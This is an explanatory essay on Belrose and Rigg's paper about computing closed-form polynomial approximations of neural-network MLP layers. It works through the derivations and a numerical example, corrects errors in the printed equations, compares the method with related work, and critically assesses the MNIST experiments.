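# "Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form" by Nora Belrose and Alice Rigg

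## What the paper asks and the ideas it starts from

Nora Belrose and Alice Rigg of EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, posted *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* on 3 February 2025. The paper gives formulas that convert one layer of a trained neural network into the polynomial that best approximates it. A polynomial is a sum of terms such as 3x₁, 2x₁² or −x₁x₂, whose coefficients a person can list and inspect. "Closed form" means that the formulas calculate these coefficients directly from the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), without a trial-and-error search.

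The paper is in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how a network computes its answers. Belrose derived the formulas and did most of the writing. Rigg ran the experiments in which altered images make the network misclassify them, and made the figure of the polynomial's features. They tested the formulas on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, where quadratic polynomials explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs.

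### The layer and its activation function

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) here means a single layer with two matrices. The layer multiplies its input x, a list of numbers, by a matrix W₁ and adds a list of constants b₁. Each of the resulting numbers, the pre-activations, belongs to one neuron and passes through a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation function. A second matrix W₂ and a second list of constants b₂ then produce the output:

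f(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

The simplest common choice for σ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. MLP layers hold about two thirds of the parameters in transformers, the networks behind large language models, according to Sharkey's *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023).

Without σ, the two matrices would multiply into one, W₂W₁, and each entry of that matrix would give how much a given input adds to a given output. With σ, the effect of one input can depend on the others. For example, if a neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) from two inputs that are each 0 or 1, its output is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so x₁ affects the output only when x₂ is 1. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) describes a layer of ReLU neurons as dividing the space of possible inputs into regions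 and acting as a different linear function in each. Sharkey points out that writing the layer as a linear map followed by a row of on/off switches explains little, because the only general way to learn which switches are on is to run the layer on the input.

Many current language models use a variant called the gated linear unit (GLU), which multiplies two linear maps of the input together, element by element (⊙), after passing one of them through an activation function:

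GLU(x) = P[(Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx)]

PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen all adopted a version called SwiGLU (*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, 2026). Removing σ gives a bilinear layer, P[(Wx) ⊙ (Vx)], in which every output is a sum of products of two inputs and is therefore exactly quadratic.

Removing the activation function from a transformer's MLPs hurts its performance surprisingly little. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) trained transformers that differed only in their MLP layers, with parameters and computation held equal, and tested them on predicting missing stretches of text. The log-perplexity (lower is better) was 1.677 with ReLU, 1.648 with the bilinear layer, which has no activation function, and 1.636 with SwiGLU. Shazeer tested only one model size, but the result showed that a transformer can do without the activation functions that make its MLPs hard to interpret.

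### The trouble with features learned from data

Most interpretability research has studied the activity inside a network as it processes text or images, rather than the network's weights. This activity is hard to interpret one neuron at a time, because a single neuron is often active in unrelated contexts, a property known as polysemanticity. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to rebuild the first network's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They hope that each direction, or feature, will stand for one recognisable thing, such as legal terminology.

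But the autoencoder learns its dictionary from a dataset, so its features may describe the dataset rather than the network. Two papers from January 2025 gave some support to this concern. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted autoencoders to the Pythia language models and to copies of them with random weights. They had a language model explain each feature, then scored how well the explanation predicted where the feature was active. In many settings the random copies scored about as well as the trained models, though the gap was wider for the smallest models. A fully randomised network has learned nothing, so its readable features must come from the text or the architecture. These features were also simpler. Most responded to one or a few specific tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas features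 in the later layers of trained models were less tied to single tokens.

Belrose also co-wrote the other paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025). Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same network and data, changing only the random starting values. They counted a feature as shared if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of its closest match in the other autoencoder (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). On an MLP in Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per autoencoder, only 30% were shared.

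Other evidence does suggest that features from trained models capture something about the model. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports little similarity between these features and features from randomised models. But doubts about the standard scores have grown since, and a good score cannot settle whether a feature belongs to the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze parts of the autoencoder at or near random values and still got an interpretability score of 0.87, against 0.90 for full training. On artificial data with known features, three of the four designs they tried recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

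Belrose and Rigg respond by going back to the weights and assuming as little as possible about the data. They have to assume something, because "the closest polynomial" is undefined until they specify which inputs count.

### What "closest" means

Their measure of closeness is least squares. Among all linear functions, or all quadratic ones, they look for the function g with the smallest average squared difference from the network f. The average runs over a stated distribution of inputs. To judge the fit, one compares this error with the variance of the network's output, which is the error one would make by always guessing the mean:

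FVU = average of ‖f(x) − g(x)‖² ÷ average of ‖f(x) − mean of f‖²

R² = 1 − FVU

FVU stands for the fraction of variance unexplained. An R² of 1 means a perfect fit, and an R² of 0 means the fit is no better than guessing the mean.

Suppose the network is a single ReLU and the input is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability.

| Input x | ReLU(x) | Best linear fit, 1/3 + x/2 | Best quadratic fit, (x + x²)/2 |
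|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −1/6 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 5/6 | 1 |

The ReLU's outputs have a variance of 2/9. The line's mean squared error is 1/18, a quarter of that variance, so its FVU is 0.25 and its R² is 0.75. The quadratic passes through all three points, so its R² is 1.

If the possible inputs also include −2 and 2, the same quadratic gives 1 at −2, where the ReLU gives 0, and 3 at 2, where the ReLU gives 2. Its R² drops to 0.375. A quadratic fitted to all five points reaches 0.98, so the best quadratic approximation to the same ReLU depends on the inputs.

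### Why Gaussian inputs

Belrose and Rigg choose a Gaussian distribution for the inputs, the bell curve extended to many dimensions, or a mixture of several Gaussians. They justify the Gaussian by the principle of maximum entropy. If we know only the mean of each input and the covariances, which record how each pair of inputs varies together, many distributions fit. The principle selects the one with the highest entropy, a measure of unpredictability, because it adds the least information to what we already know. For a given mean and covariance, that distribution is the Gaussian. In one dimension, with the variance fixed at 1, a Gaussian has an entropy of about 2.05 bits, while a flat distribution has 1.79. Heap and colleagues appeal to the same fact when they speculate that their autoencoders did so badly at rebuilding the activity produced by Gaussian noise because such noise is, in a sense,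 the least structured input possible.

The formulas take only means and covariances from the training set, so a polynomial fitted under this assumption cannot capture the set's other peculiarities. If the inputs are standard Gaussian noise, with independent coordinates of variance 1, the polynomial depends on the weights alone.

The argument justifies choosing a Gaussian when little is known about the data, but researchers rarely know so little. Handwritten digits consist of connected strokes on an empty background, while a random draw from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance looks more like a smudge. A polynomial that imitates the network well on Gaussian samples may not do so on digits, so researchers have to measure how well it does. Belrose and Rigg accept that the Gaussian assumption is too restrictive for some purposes. In those cases, they recommend starting from the Gaussian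 solution and adjusting it on samples from the distribution of interest.

### The precursor: reading a bilinear layer

The interest in quadratics in particular comes from earlier work on bilinear layers. In 2023, Sharkey proposed that these layers would be easier to understand than ordinary MLPs because their outputs are sums of pairwise interactions. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg turned the proposal into a method in *Weight-based Decomposition* in June 2024. That autumn the three, joined by José Oramas and Sharkey, gave a fuller account in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability*, which appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. Belrose commented on drafts of both papers.

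The method starts from a single hidden number in a bilinear layer, the product (w·x)(v·x), where w and v are rows of the two weight matrices. Multiplied out, it is a sum of terms wᵢvⱼxᵢxⱼ, one for every pair of inputs. The coefficients form a square table, the interaction matrix, and the product becomes xᵀ(wvᵀ)x. Since xᵢxⱼ and xⱼxᵢ are the same number, only the sum of their two coefficients matters, and one may divide it equally between them:

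bᵢⱼ = ½(wᵢvⱼ + wⱼvᵢ)

This makes the matrix symmetric without changing the output. The matrix for a whole output, such as the network's score for the digit 3, is Q, the sum of all the hidden numbers' matrices, each weighted by how much its hidden number contributes to that score.

Any symmetric matrix has a set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another, each with a real number, its eigenvalue λ. In terms of these the output is

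xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

where v₁, v₂ and so on now stand for the eigenvectors. For a small case, take the product x₁x₂. Its symmetric matrix has ½ in the two off-diagonal places and zeros elsewhere, its eigenvalues are ½ and −½, and the formula gives

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

The mixed product has become two separate squares. In general, each term involves a single direction in the input. The size of λ shows how much that direction matters, and the sign of λ shows whether a match raises or lowers the score. The sum exactly equals the layer's output, and the calculation doesn't require a dataset.

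Pearce and colleagues applied this to networks with one bilinear layer trained on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. Each eigenvector has one entry per input pixel, so it can be displayed as an image. For the digit 5, the two leading positive eigenvectors matched the horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two matched the lower part. Negative eigenvectors matched signs of some other digit, such as an upward curve at the top right. Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were sizable. In the June version, Pearce and colleagues kept only ten eigenvectors per digit, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

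The leading eigenvectors were also stable. When the team trained the same network several times from different random starts, the top eigenvectors had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. This result isn't directly comparable to Paulo and Belrose's finding that autoencoders shared only 30% of their features. Those autoencoders differed even though they were trained on the same network, whereas a given matrix Q has a fixed decomposition, so any variation in the eigenvectors came from retraining the network. MNIST is also a far easier subject than a language model. The clean pictures depended partly on adding random noise to the images during training, because without it the eigenvectors put weight on stray pixels near the edge.

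For deeper networks, the method is less independent of data than it first appears. It needs a meaningful output to decompose, such as one of the ten outputs of a digit classifier. A layer in the middle of a language model has no such outputs, so Pearce and colleagues used output directions from sparse autoencoders, which are trained on data.

The more serious limit is that the method requires a network with bilinear layers, as one of the team's own tests shows. A public interpretability challenge had asked researchers to work out the rule an image classifier followed, which was to compare each image with one particular picture of a 1 and with its negative. In a bilinear network trained on the same task, the method immediately revealed a single large eigenvalue whose eigenvector showed the target picture. The method did not work on the network used in the challenge.

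One way around this is to convert an existing model. SwiGLU's activation function contains a parameter β, and lowering β to zero makes the function linear and the layer bilinear. Pearce and colleagues gradually did this to TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, while continuing to train it on 400 million tokens. Its loss ended up about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that had the same extra training without the conversion. This increase is small, but the eigenvectors then describe the converted model, which may not compute things in the same way as the original.

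Belrose and Rigg wanted to apply the same analysis to ordinary networks without removing their ReLUs or other activation functions. They compute the quadratic function closest to the layer and take that function's eigenvectors. The decomposition is exact for a bilinear layer, but here it describes only an approximation of the layer. R² measures how closely the approximation matches the layer on the inputs tested.

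## How the best-fitting polynomial is calculated

Finding the polynomial closest to the network's output is a regression problem. Ordinary regression estimates the averages it needs from a finite set of observations. Belrose and Rigg instead assume that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution and calculate the averages from the network's weights.

### The linear case

With one input and one output, the best straight line has a slope equal to the covariance of input and output divided by the variance of the input. In the three-point ReLU example above, the covariance was 1/3 and the variance 2/3, hence the slope of 1/2. With many inputs the same rule takes a matrix form. The best linear function is g(x) = βᵀx + α, with

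β = Cov[x]⁻¹ Cov[x, f(x)]

α = E[f(x)] − βᵀE[x]

E is the average over the input distribution. Cov[x] is the matrix of covariances between inputs, and Cov[x, f(x)] is the matrix of covariances between each input and each output. The mean μ and covariance Σ of the inputs are already known, so only the mean output and the covariances between inputs and outputs have to be calculated.

For an arbitrary distribution over images of 784 pixels, each of these expectations would be an integral over 784 variables. Gaussian inputs reduce it to an integral over one variable. A weighted sum of jointly Gaussian variables is itself Gaussian, so each pre-activation y = w·x + b is Gaussian with mean m = w·μ + b and variance s² = wᵀΣw, and the activation function σ depends only on y.

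Take ReLU, and write y = m + sz, where z is a standard Gaussian variable with density φ. Let Φ(t) be the probability that z is below t. The neuron is active when z > −m/s, which happens with probability Φ(m/s). Integrating m + sz over that range gives

E[ReLU(y)] = mΦ(m/s) + sφ(m/s)

Multiplying the neurons' averages by W₂ and adding b₂ gives the mean output. Thompson and McCrory (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons*, start from the same formula to find out how measurement errors in the inputs affect a network's predictions. They compared their exact results with random sampling on a small network that estimates the condition of lithium-ion cells. The difference shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, as expected if the formulas are correct and the only error comes from sampling.

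GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, also has a closed-form average. Most other activation functions require numerical integration, which is fast and very accurate here because the integral is over a single variable.

The covariances come from Stein's lemma, a standard result about Gaussian variables:

Cov(xⱼ, σ(y)) = Cov(xⱼ, y) · E[σ′(y)]

Here σ′ is the slope of the activation function. The proof uses integration by parts and the fact that the slope of the Gaussian density at y is the density times −(y − m)/s². ReLU has no slope at zero, but *Avoiding Kernel Fixed Points* (2020) proves a version of the lemma that allows such kinks.

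Let D be the diagonal matrix that holds E[σ′(y)] for each neuron. Stein's lemma gives Cov[x, f(x)] = ΣW₁ᵀDW₂ᵀ. Multiplying by Cov[x]⁻¹, which is Σ⁻¹, cancels the covariance matrix and leaves

βᵀ = W₂ D W₁

The slope of a ReLU is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is not, so its average is the probability that the neuron is active, Φ(m/s). The best linear approximation therefore replaces each neuron's slope of 0 or 1 with this probability. If the inputs have mean zero and the constants b₁ are zero, every neuron is active half the time, and the approximation is ½W₂W₁. Otherwise the approximation depends on the input distribution, but only through m and s.

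Engineers have used this result for decades under the name Bussgang decomposition. In 1952 Julian Bussgang studied how components such as amplifiers distort Gaussian signals. Demir and Björnson (2020), in *The Bussgang Decomposition of Non-Linear Systems*, explain that the output equals a scaled copy of the input plus a distortion that is uncorrelated with the input. The scale is the average slope of the distorting function. When several Gaussian signals each pass through their own component, the scales form the diagonal matrix D. They also warn that the distortion, though uncorrelated with the input, is not independent of it. The distortion is a fixed function of the input, and for a neural network it contains everything nonlinear that the layer does.

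### Adding the quadratic terms

A quadratic function of x is a linear function of a longer list, z, which contains the inputs and their pairwise products: x₁, x₂, …, x₁², x₁x₂, …. The regression formula still applies, with z in place of x. It now uses the covariances among the entries of z and between those entries and the network's output.

The covariances within z involve averages of up to four inputs multiplied together. For Gaussian variables, a formula that Leon Isserlis published in 1918 reduces these to covariances. If the means are zero, then

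E[x₁x₂x₃x₄] = Cov(x₁,x₂)Cov(x₃,x₄) + Cov(x₁,x₃)Cov(x₂,x₄) + Cov(x₁,x₄)Cov(x₂,x₃)

with one term for each way of dividing the four variables into pairs. A longer version handles nonzero means.

The covariances with the output are harder, because they require E[σ(y)xₖxₗ], an average over three correlated variables with a nonlinear function of one of them. Belrose and Rigg solve this with what they call their master theorem. It splits each input into a part that the pre-activation predicts and a remainder:

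xₖ = pₖ + qₖy + rₖ

The slope qₖ is Cov(xₖ, y)/s², and the constant pₖ is E[xₖ] − qₖm. This is a small linear regression of the input on the pre-activation, so the remainder rₖ has mean zero and no correlation with y. For jointly Gaussian variables, no correlation implies independence. Multiplying out xₖxₗ and averaging, every term with a single remainder vanishes, and the result is

E[σ(y)xₖxₗ] = qₖqₗE[σ(y)y²] + (pₖqₗ + pₗqₖ)E[σ(y)y] + (pₖpₗ + Cov(rₖ, rₗ))E[σ(y)]

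where Cov(rₖ, rₗ) = Cov(xₖ, xₗ) − Cov(xₖ, y)Cov(xₗ, y)/s². Only y appears in the three remaining averages. For ReLU they follow from the same kind of integral as the mean. A product of n inputs expands into 3ⁿ terms in the same way, so the method extends to cubic and higher polynomials.

### A worked example

The following example is not in Belrose and Rigg's paper. Let the network be one neuron, f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with two independent standard Gaussian inputs. The pre-activation y = x₁ + x₂ has mean 0 and variance 2.

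The mean output is √2·φ(0) = 0.564. The neuron is active half the time, so the linear part is 0.5(x₁ + x₂).

For the quadratic part, y predicts half of each input: q₁ = q₂ = ½ and p₁ = p₂ = 0. The remainders have variance ½ and covariance −½, since with the sum fixed, one input can only rise if the other falls. The one-variable average E[ReLU(y)y²] is 2.257. Then

E[f(x)x₁²] = ¼(2.257) + ½(0.564) = 0.846

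E[f(x)x₁x₂] = ¼(2.257) − ½(0.564) = 0.282

Subtracting the product of the means gives a covariance with the output of 0.282 for both x₁² and x₁x₂. The variance of x₁² is 2 and that of x₁x₂ is 1, and the features are uncorrelated with one another, so each coefficient is a covariance divided by a variance: 0.141 for x₁² and x₂², and 0.282 for x₁x₂. These combine into a perfect square:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≈ 0.564 + 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 0.141((x₁ + x₂)² − 2)

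The output has a variance of 0.682. The linear part contributes 0.5, which gives an R² of about 0.73. The quadratic term contributes another 0.159 and raises the R² to 0.967.

A high R² still allows large errors on rare inputs. When both inputs are 1, the approximation gives 1.85 and the ReLU gives 2. When both are −3, which is very unlikely under this distribution, the approximation gives 2.36 but the ReLU gives 0, because the squared term grows in both directions.

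When there are many neurons, computing R² exactly also requires the variance of the combined output, which depends on the average product of every pair of ReLUs. Thompson and McCrory derive a formula for these products that uses only standard one- and two-variable Gaussian integrals.

### Mixtures and gated layers

The experiments on handwritten digits model each digit class as its own Gaussian. Belrose and Rigg calculate the covariances of this mixture with the law of total covariance, which adds the average covariance within the classes to the covariance between the class means. For example, a pixel and an output may vary together among images of a 3, and their averages may also both differ between 3s and 8s. The single-Gaussian formulas give each class's mean output and covariances.

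The linear fit is still exact and takes little compute, since it only requires inverting a 784 × 784 matrix (or a smaller one, after dropping pixels that never change). But it no longer has the simple form W₂DW₁, because each class has its own covariance matrix and its own probability of activating each neuron, so the covariance matrices don't cancel. Demir and Björnson note the same limit on Bussgang's result, where the matrix of scales is generally no longer diagonal if the inputs are not Gaussian.

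Gated linear units need no new theory. Each hidden number is a product u·σ(v), where u and v are both linear in the input and therefore jointly Gaussian. Stein's lemma gives its average:

E[uσ(v)] = E[u]E[σ(v)] + Cov(u, v)E[σ′(v)]

The linear fit requires E[uσ(v)xⱼ], which is covered by the two-input case of the master theorem. The quadratic fit requires the three-input case. For SwiGLU, the one-variable averages must be computed by numerical integration, so the formulas are not strictly closed-form.

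Belrose and Rigg released polyapprox, a code library for NumPy and PyTorch that calculates the approximations for both MLPs and gated linear units.

### Errors in the printed formulas

Several equations in the February 2025 version of the paper contain mistakes, and three of them would give wrong answers if implemented as printed. In equation 6, φ is the activation function. In equations 9 and 16, X is the pre-activation and g(X) is the activation. The paper's α, β and ε correspond to p, q and r above.

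| Equation | As printed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | E[φ(yᵢ)xⱼ] = Cov(yᵢ, xⱼ)E[φ′(yᵢ)] | E[φ(yᵢ)xⱼ] = Cov(yᵢ, xⱼ)E[φ′(yᵢ)] + E[φ(yᵢ)]E[xⱼ] |
| 9 | The sum runs from k = 0 to n − 1 | The sum runs from k = 0 to n |
| 16 (last term) | α₁α₂Cov(ε₁, ε₂)E[g(X)] | (α₁α₂ + Cov(ε₁, ε₂))E[g(X)] |

Equation 6 as printed is correct only when the inputs have mean zero, which is not true of the pixels of a digit. The sum in equation 9 should run to n, as it does in the paper's proof, because stopping at n − 1 drops the term with the highest power of X. Equation 16 is missing a plus sign. When the variables have mean zero, both α's are zero, so the printed version leaves out the covariance of the remainders and gives 0.564 instead of 0.282 for E[f(x)x₁x₂] in the worked example.

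The paper also has some smaller errors. Equation 4 needs a transpose under the paper's own definition of covariance, and equation 31, for the mean output of a whole network, omits b₂. In the appendix, the recursion for higher moments of ReLU should contain powers of −μ/σ rather than μ/σ (σ is the standard deviation there). An alternative formula with the incomplete gamma function gives 0.71 instead of 0.5 for the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is positive. These errors don't undermine the method, because the derivation leads to the correct formulas.

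### Why the quadratic fits were not closed-form

The quadratic formulas are hard to use on images of digits because they involve so many features. An image of 784 pixels has 784 × 785 / 2 = 307,720 squares and products of two pixels, or 308,504 features with the pixels themselves. The covariance matrix of the squares and products has 9.47 × 10¹⁰ entries, which take up about 379 gigabytes at four bytes each. This is far more than the memory of the H100 graphics card that Belrose and Rigg mention. Solving the regression takes time proportional to the cube of the number of features, or the sixth power of the number of pixels, so doubling the pixels would multiply the work by 64.

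The problem does not arise for standard Gaussian inputs, because the features are then uncorrelated, as in the worked example. The covariance matrix has only ones and twos on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each coefficient can be calculated with one division.

Belrose and Rigg therefore calculated the quadratic for standard Gaussian inputs, then adjusted its coefficients by stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, on random samples from the mixture of digit Gaussians. So the quadratic approximations in their experiments are not closed-form solutions, though the linear ones are.

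The problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck in a false minimum, and Belrose and Rigg argue that the adjusted coefficients should therefore be excellent approximations. But convexity doesn't guarantee that the search ran for long enough, and they attribute the visible noise in their quadratic results to this procedure. If the search stopped too soon, the results would understate how well a quadratic can fit, since the true optimum has the lowest possible error on the mixture.

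The difficulty comes from the mixture and not from the correlations between pixels. Any single Gaussian can be rewritten as x = μ + Lu, where u is standard Gaussian and LLᵀ = Σ. The network is then an MLP in u, with first matrix W₁L and constants W₁μ + b₁. One solves the easy problem for u and converts the answer back, and a quadratic in u remains a quadratic in x. The interaction matrix for one output turns out to be

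Q = ½ Σᵢ cᵢ E[σ″(yᵢ)] wᵢwᵢᵀ

where the sum runs over the neurons, wᵢ is the neuron's row of W₁, cᵢ is its weight in that output, and σ″ measures the curvature of the activation function. For ReLU, the average curvature is φ(m/s)/s, the density of the pre-activation at zero. A neuron that is almost always on or almost always off therefore adds little to the quadratic part.

The best-fitting quadratic for a single Gaussian with the digits' overall mean and covariance could have been calculated exactly and with little compute. But with ten classes, a rescaling that makes the 3s standard Gaussian still leaves each of the other nine digits with its own mean and covariance.

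A cubic polynomial would be harder to write down than a quadratic under any input distribution, because a 784-pixel image has about 80.6 million products of three pixel values. Belrose and Rigg consider quadratics the practical limit for layers with tens of thousands of inputs.

### Taylor and Hermite expansions

Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues (2021), in *NN2Poly*, had already converted trained networks into polynomials by replacing each activation function with its Taylor expansion around zero. The expansion matches the function's value, slope and higher derivatives at that one point. It is very accurate near zero but can be badly wrong further away, whereas a least-squares fit keeps the average error low by allowing small errors everywhere.

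GELU's quadratic Taylor expansion at zero is 0.5y + 0.399y², while its least-squares quadratic fit for a standard Gaussian y is 0.071 + 0.5y + 0.212y². The Taylor expansion is exact at y = 0, where the least-squares fit is off by 0.07. At y = 2, GELU is 1.95, the least-squares fit is 1.92 and the Taylor expansion is 2.60.

Morala and colleagues keep pre-activations near zero by restricting the weights during training. They scale inputs to between −1 and 1 and require the absolute values of each neuron's weights to sum to 1. This makes the method less suitable for networks that someone else has already trained. The method also excludes ReLU, which has no derivative at zero. CRAN's *Package 'nn2poly'*, the documentation for their software, lists only tanh, softplus, sigmoid and linear activations.

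The advantage of NN2Poly is that it handles deep networks, by feeding each layer's polynomial into the next. The degree multiplies at each layer, reaching 81 after four hidden layers with cubic expansions, so Morala and colleagues cap it in practice. They tested the method on tabular data with few variables and left images to future work.

Hermite expansions are closer to what Belrose and Rigg do. The Hermite polynomials begin 1, t, t² − 1, and under a standard Gaussian each is uncorrelated with every polynomial of lower degree. The coefficients can therefore be calculated one at a time, and cutting the series off at any degree leaves the best approximation of that degree in mean squared error. The worked example is the series 0.564 + 0.707t + 0.282(t² − 1), with t = (x₁ + x₂)/√2. For a single Gaussian, expanding every neuron in this way and combining the results with W₂ gives the same polynomial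 as the regression. This method also allows cubic or higher approximations without a list of millions of coefficients, although a reader would want to inspect that list.

In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety theory, used Hermite expansions to estimate a deep network's average output over Gaussian inputs without running any inputs through it (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*). After the first layer the activations are no longer Gaussian, so the single-layer formulas don't apply exactly. Wu and colleagues track the means and covariances from layer to layer, along with higher-order corrections that would be zero for a Gaussian.

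Wu and colleagues tested their method on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer. With the same amount of computation, their best versions had an error around 1,000 times lower than random sampling on networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times lower on networks with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The networks had random weights, which the theoretical guarantees depend on. Training creates structure in the weights that the method does not account for, and Wu and colleagues leave trained networks as an open problem.

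## What the polynomial reveals about a network

Belrose and Rigg tested their formulas on a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which they trained to classify MNIST's handwritten digits by giving each of the ten digits a score. They used batches of 64 images, a weight decay of 0.1 (a pull towards smaller weights) and a warm-up in which the learning rate rises over 1,000 steps. They saved copies of the network during training. They don't report the number of hidden neurons.

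For each copy, they fitted a linear and a quadratic approximant, using the mixture of ten digit Gaussians as the input distribution. They chose MNIST because such a mixture imitates it unusually well, and they say people struggle to tell samples from the mixture apart from real digits. MNIST is therefore close to a best case for the method.

### How well the quadratic fits

At the end of training, the quadratic approximant explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. Belrose and Rigg measured this on random samples from the Gaussian mixture, not on the digits themselves. They argue that because the fit is so close, what one learns about the polynomial also applies to the network.

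But a quadratic fits many ReLUs well when the inputs are Gaussian. The R² of 0.967 in the worked example applies to every ReLU neuron whose pre-activation has a mean of zero, regardless of what the network has learned. Changing the mean changes how often the neuron is active. The same calculation gives these figures for other means:

| Share of inputs on which the neuron is active | R² of best linear fit | R² of best quadratic fit |
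|---|---|---|
| 84% | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| 16% | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| 2% | 0.09 | 0.35 |

A layer's output is a weighted sum of its neurons. With random output weights, the neurons' variances add up on average, so the layer would score about the same as its neurons. Training can raise the score if the neurons' linear parts reinforce one another, or lower it if they cancel. For example, ReLU(y) + ReLU(−y) equals |y|, which has no linear part when y is a centred Gaussian, and the best quadratic explains only 88% of its variance.

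A result above 95% is therefore roughly what we would expect from a layer whose neurons are active about half the time, even if it had learned nothing. The result is still some evidence that the network doesn't rely on rarely active neurons, since the score would probably have been much lower if it did. But most of the score may come from the shape of ReLU and the Gaussian assumption.

### Pictures of the features

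For the digit 3, Belrose and Rigg displayed the linear approximant's coefficients and the quadratic approximant's top eigenvector as images at successive points in an extra-long training run. Both images begin as noise. The shape of a 3 then appears, first in the linear image and later in the quadratic one. Belrose and Rigg found the images easiest to interpret between training steps 2¹² and 2¹⁴ (4,096 and 16,384). After that, the network starts to overfit, learning peculiarities of the training images, and artifacts appear in the quadratic image.

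The digit shapes must come from what training did to the weights. The Gaussian mixture stays the same throughout training, so if it produced the shapes, they would also appear in the untrained network, which shows only noise. Sparse autoencoders often do badly on this kind of comparison between trained and untrained networks, as Heap and colleagues found with random language models.

The images are otherwise weak evidence. They show one digit in one network, and readers must judge the resemblance by eye. Belrose and Rigg don't report how much of the quadratic the top eigenvector accounts for. They also don't test whether a network trained from a different random start gives the same image, a check that Pearce and colleagues made for bilinear layers. The images also get worse late in training, so a network's polynomial may be harder to read once it is fully trained than at an earlier stage.

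### Removing the directions that the linear fit uses

An experiment that altered the test images gives stronger evidence. The linear approximant has a table β of 784 × 10 coefficients, one for each pair of a pixel and a digit. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits this table into ten parts:

β = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ₁₀u₁₀v₁₀ᵀ

Each u is a pattern of pixels, each v is a pattern of scores for the ten digits, and σ is the strength of the connection between them. The pixel patterns are at right angles to one another. Rigg removed the k strongest patterns from every test image:

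x → x − (u₁·x)u₁ − … − (uₖ·x)uₖ

Rigg then gave the altered images to the original ReLU network. Its accuracy fell below 50% once four patterns were gone. With all ten gone, the network did about as well as random guessing, although a person can still read the digits.

This failure is guaranteed for the linear approximant, because without the ten patterns βᵀx is zero for every image, so every image gets the same scores. The ReLU network would have kept some of its accuracy if it had been able to use the other 774 dimensions, which it still receives unchanged and which contain enough information for a person to recognise the digit. The experiment counts as causal evidence because Rigg removed what the polynomial depends on and the network failed too. A high R² only shows that the polynomial and the network give similar outputs on the same inputs.

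The experiment also used real digits, unlike the R² measurement. As more patterns were removed, the accuracy of the network and both approximants fell by similar amounts. Belrose and Rigg conclude that the approximants capture how the network behaves on inputs unlike its training data. But matching accuracy is weaker evidence than matching answers, because two classifiers can each get half the images right and fail on different ones, and all classifiers that guess at random have about the same accuracy.

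The paper reports no control that removes ten random directions. Removing them would take away on average only 10/784, or 1.3%, of an image's squared length, so the network's accuracy would probably have dropped little. The network might fail on any large and unfamiliar change, so a stronger control would change the images as much as the attack does, but in other directions. Another control would remove ten directions taken from an ordinary linear classifier trained on MNIST. If that lowered accuracy as much, the attack would be evidence about how digits differ in general, and using the network's weights would have added little.

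### The proposal for transformers

Belrose and Rigg did not test the method on a transformer, but they hope it will help interpret one. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of d numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this list and adds its output to it. A quadratic approximation of an MLP layer would have one interaction matrix for each of the d outputs, and each matrix has d eigenvectors, giving d² directions. The smallest GPT-2 language model has d = 768, so it would have 589,824 directions per MLP layer. With so many directions, each might represent something more specific than a single neuron does, as sparse autoencoder features are supposed to. Researchers could try to interpret a direction by checking which next tokens it makes more likely.

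Belrose and Rigg acknowledge that their approach can do little on its own to interpret a model if even the best quadratic fits a layer poorly. Several papers have since measured how close transformer layers are to linear functions or low-degree polynomials.

### How linear transformer layers are

In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) recorded the inputs and outputs of every MLP layer in three small language models on Wikipedia text, and calculated the best linear fit for each layer. Counting layers from 0, the R² in GPT-2 ranged from 0.22 in layer 8 to 0.996 in layer 2. The range was 0.45 to 0.99 in Pythia-160m and 0.37 to 0.98 in llama-160m. Layer 1 scored 0.95 in GPT-2 but 0.45 in Pythia-160m, although the two models have the same width, number of layers and activation function. Whipp concludes that linearity depends on what a particular layer has learned and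 not on the architecture. The scores barely changed on *Moby-Dick* or on a book of mathematical puzzles.

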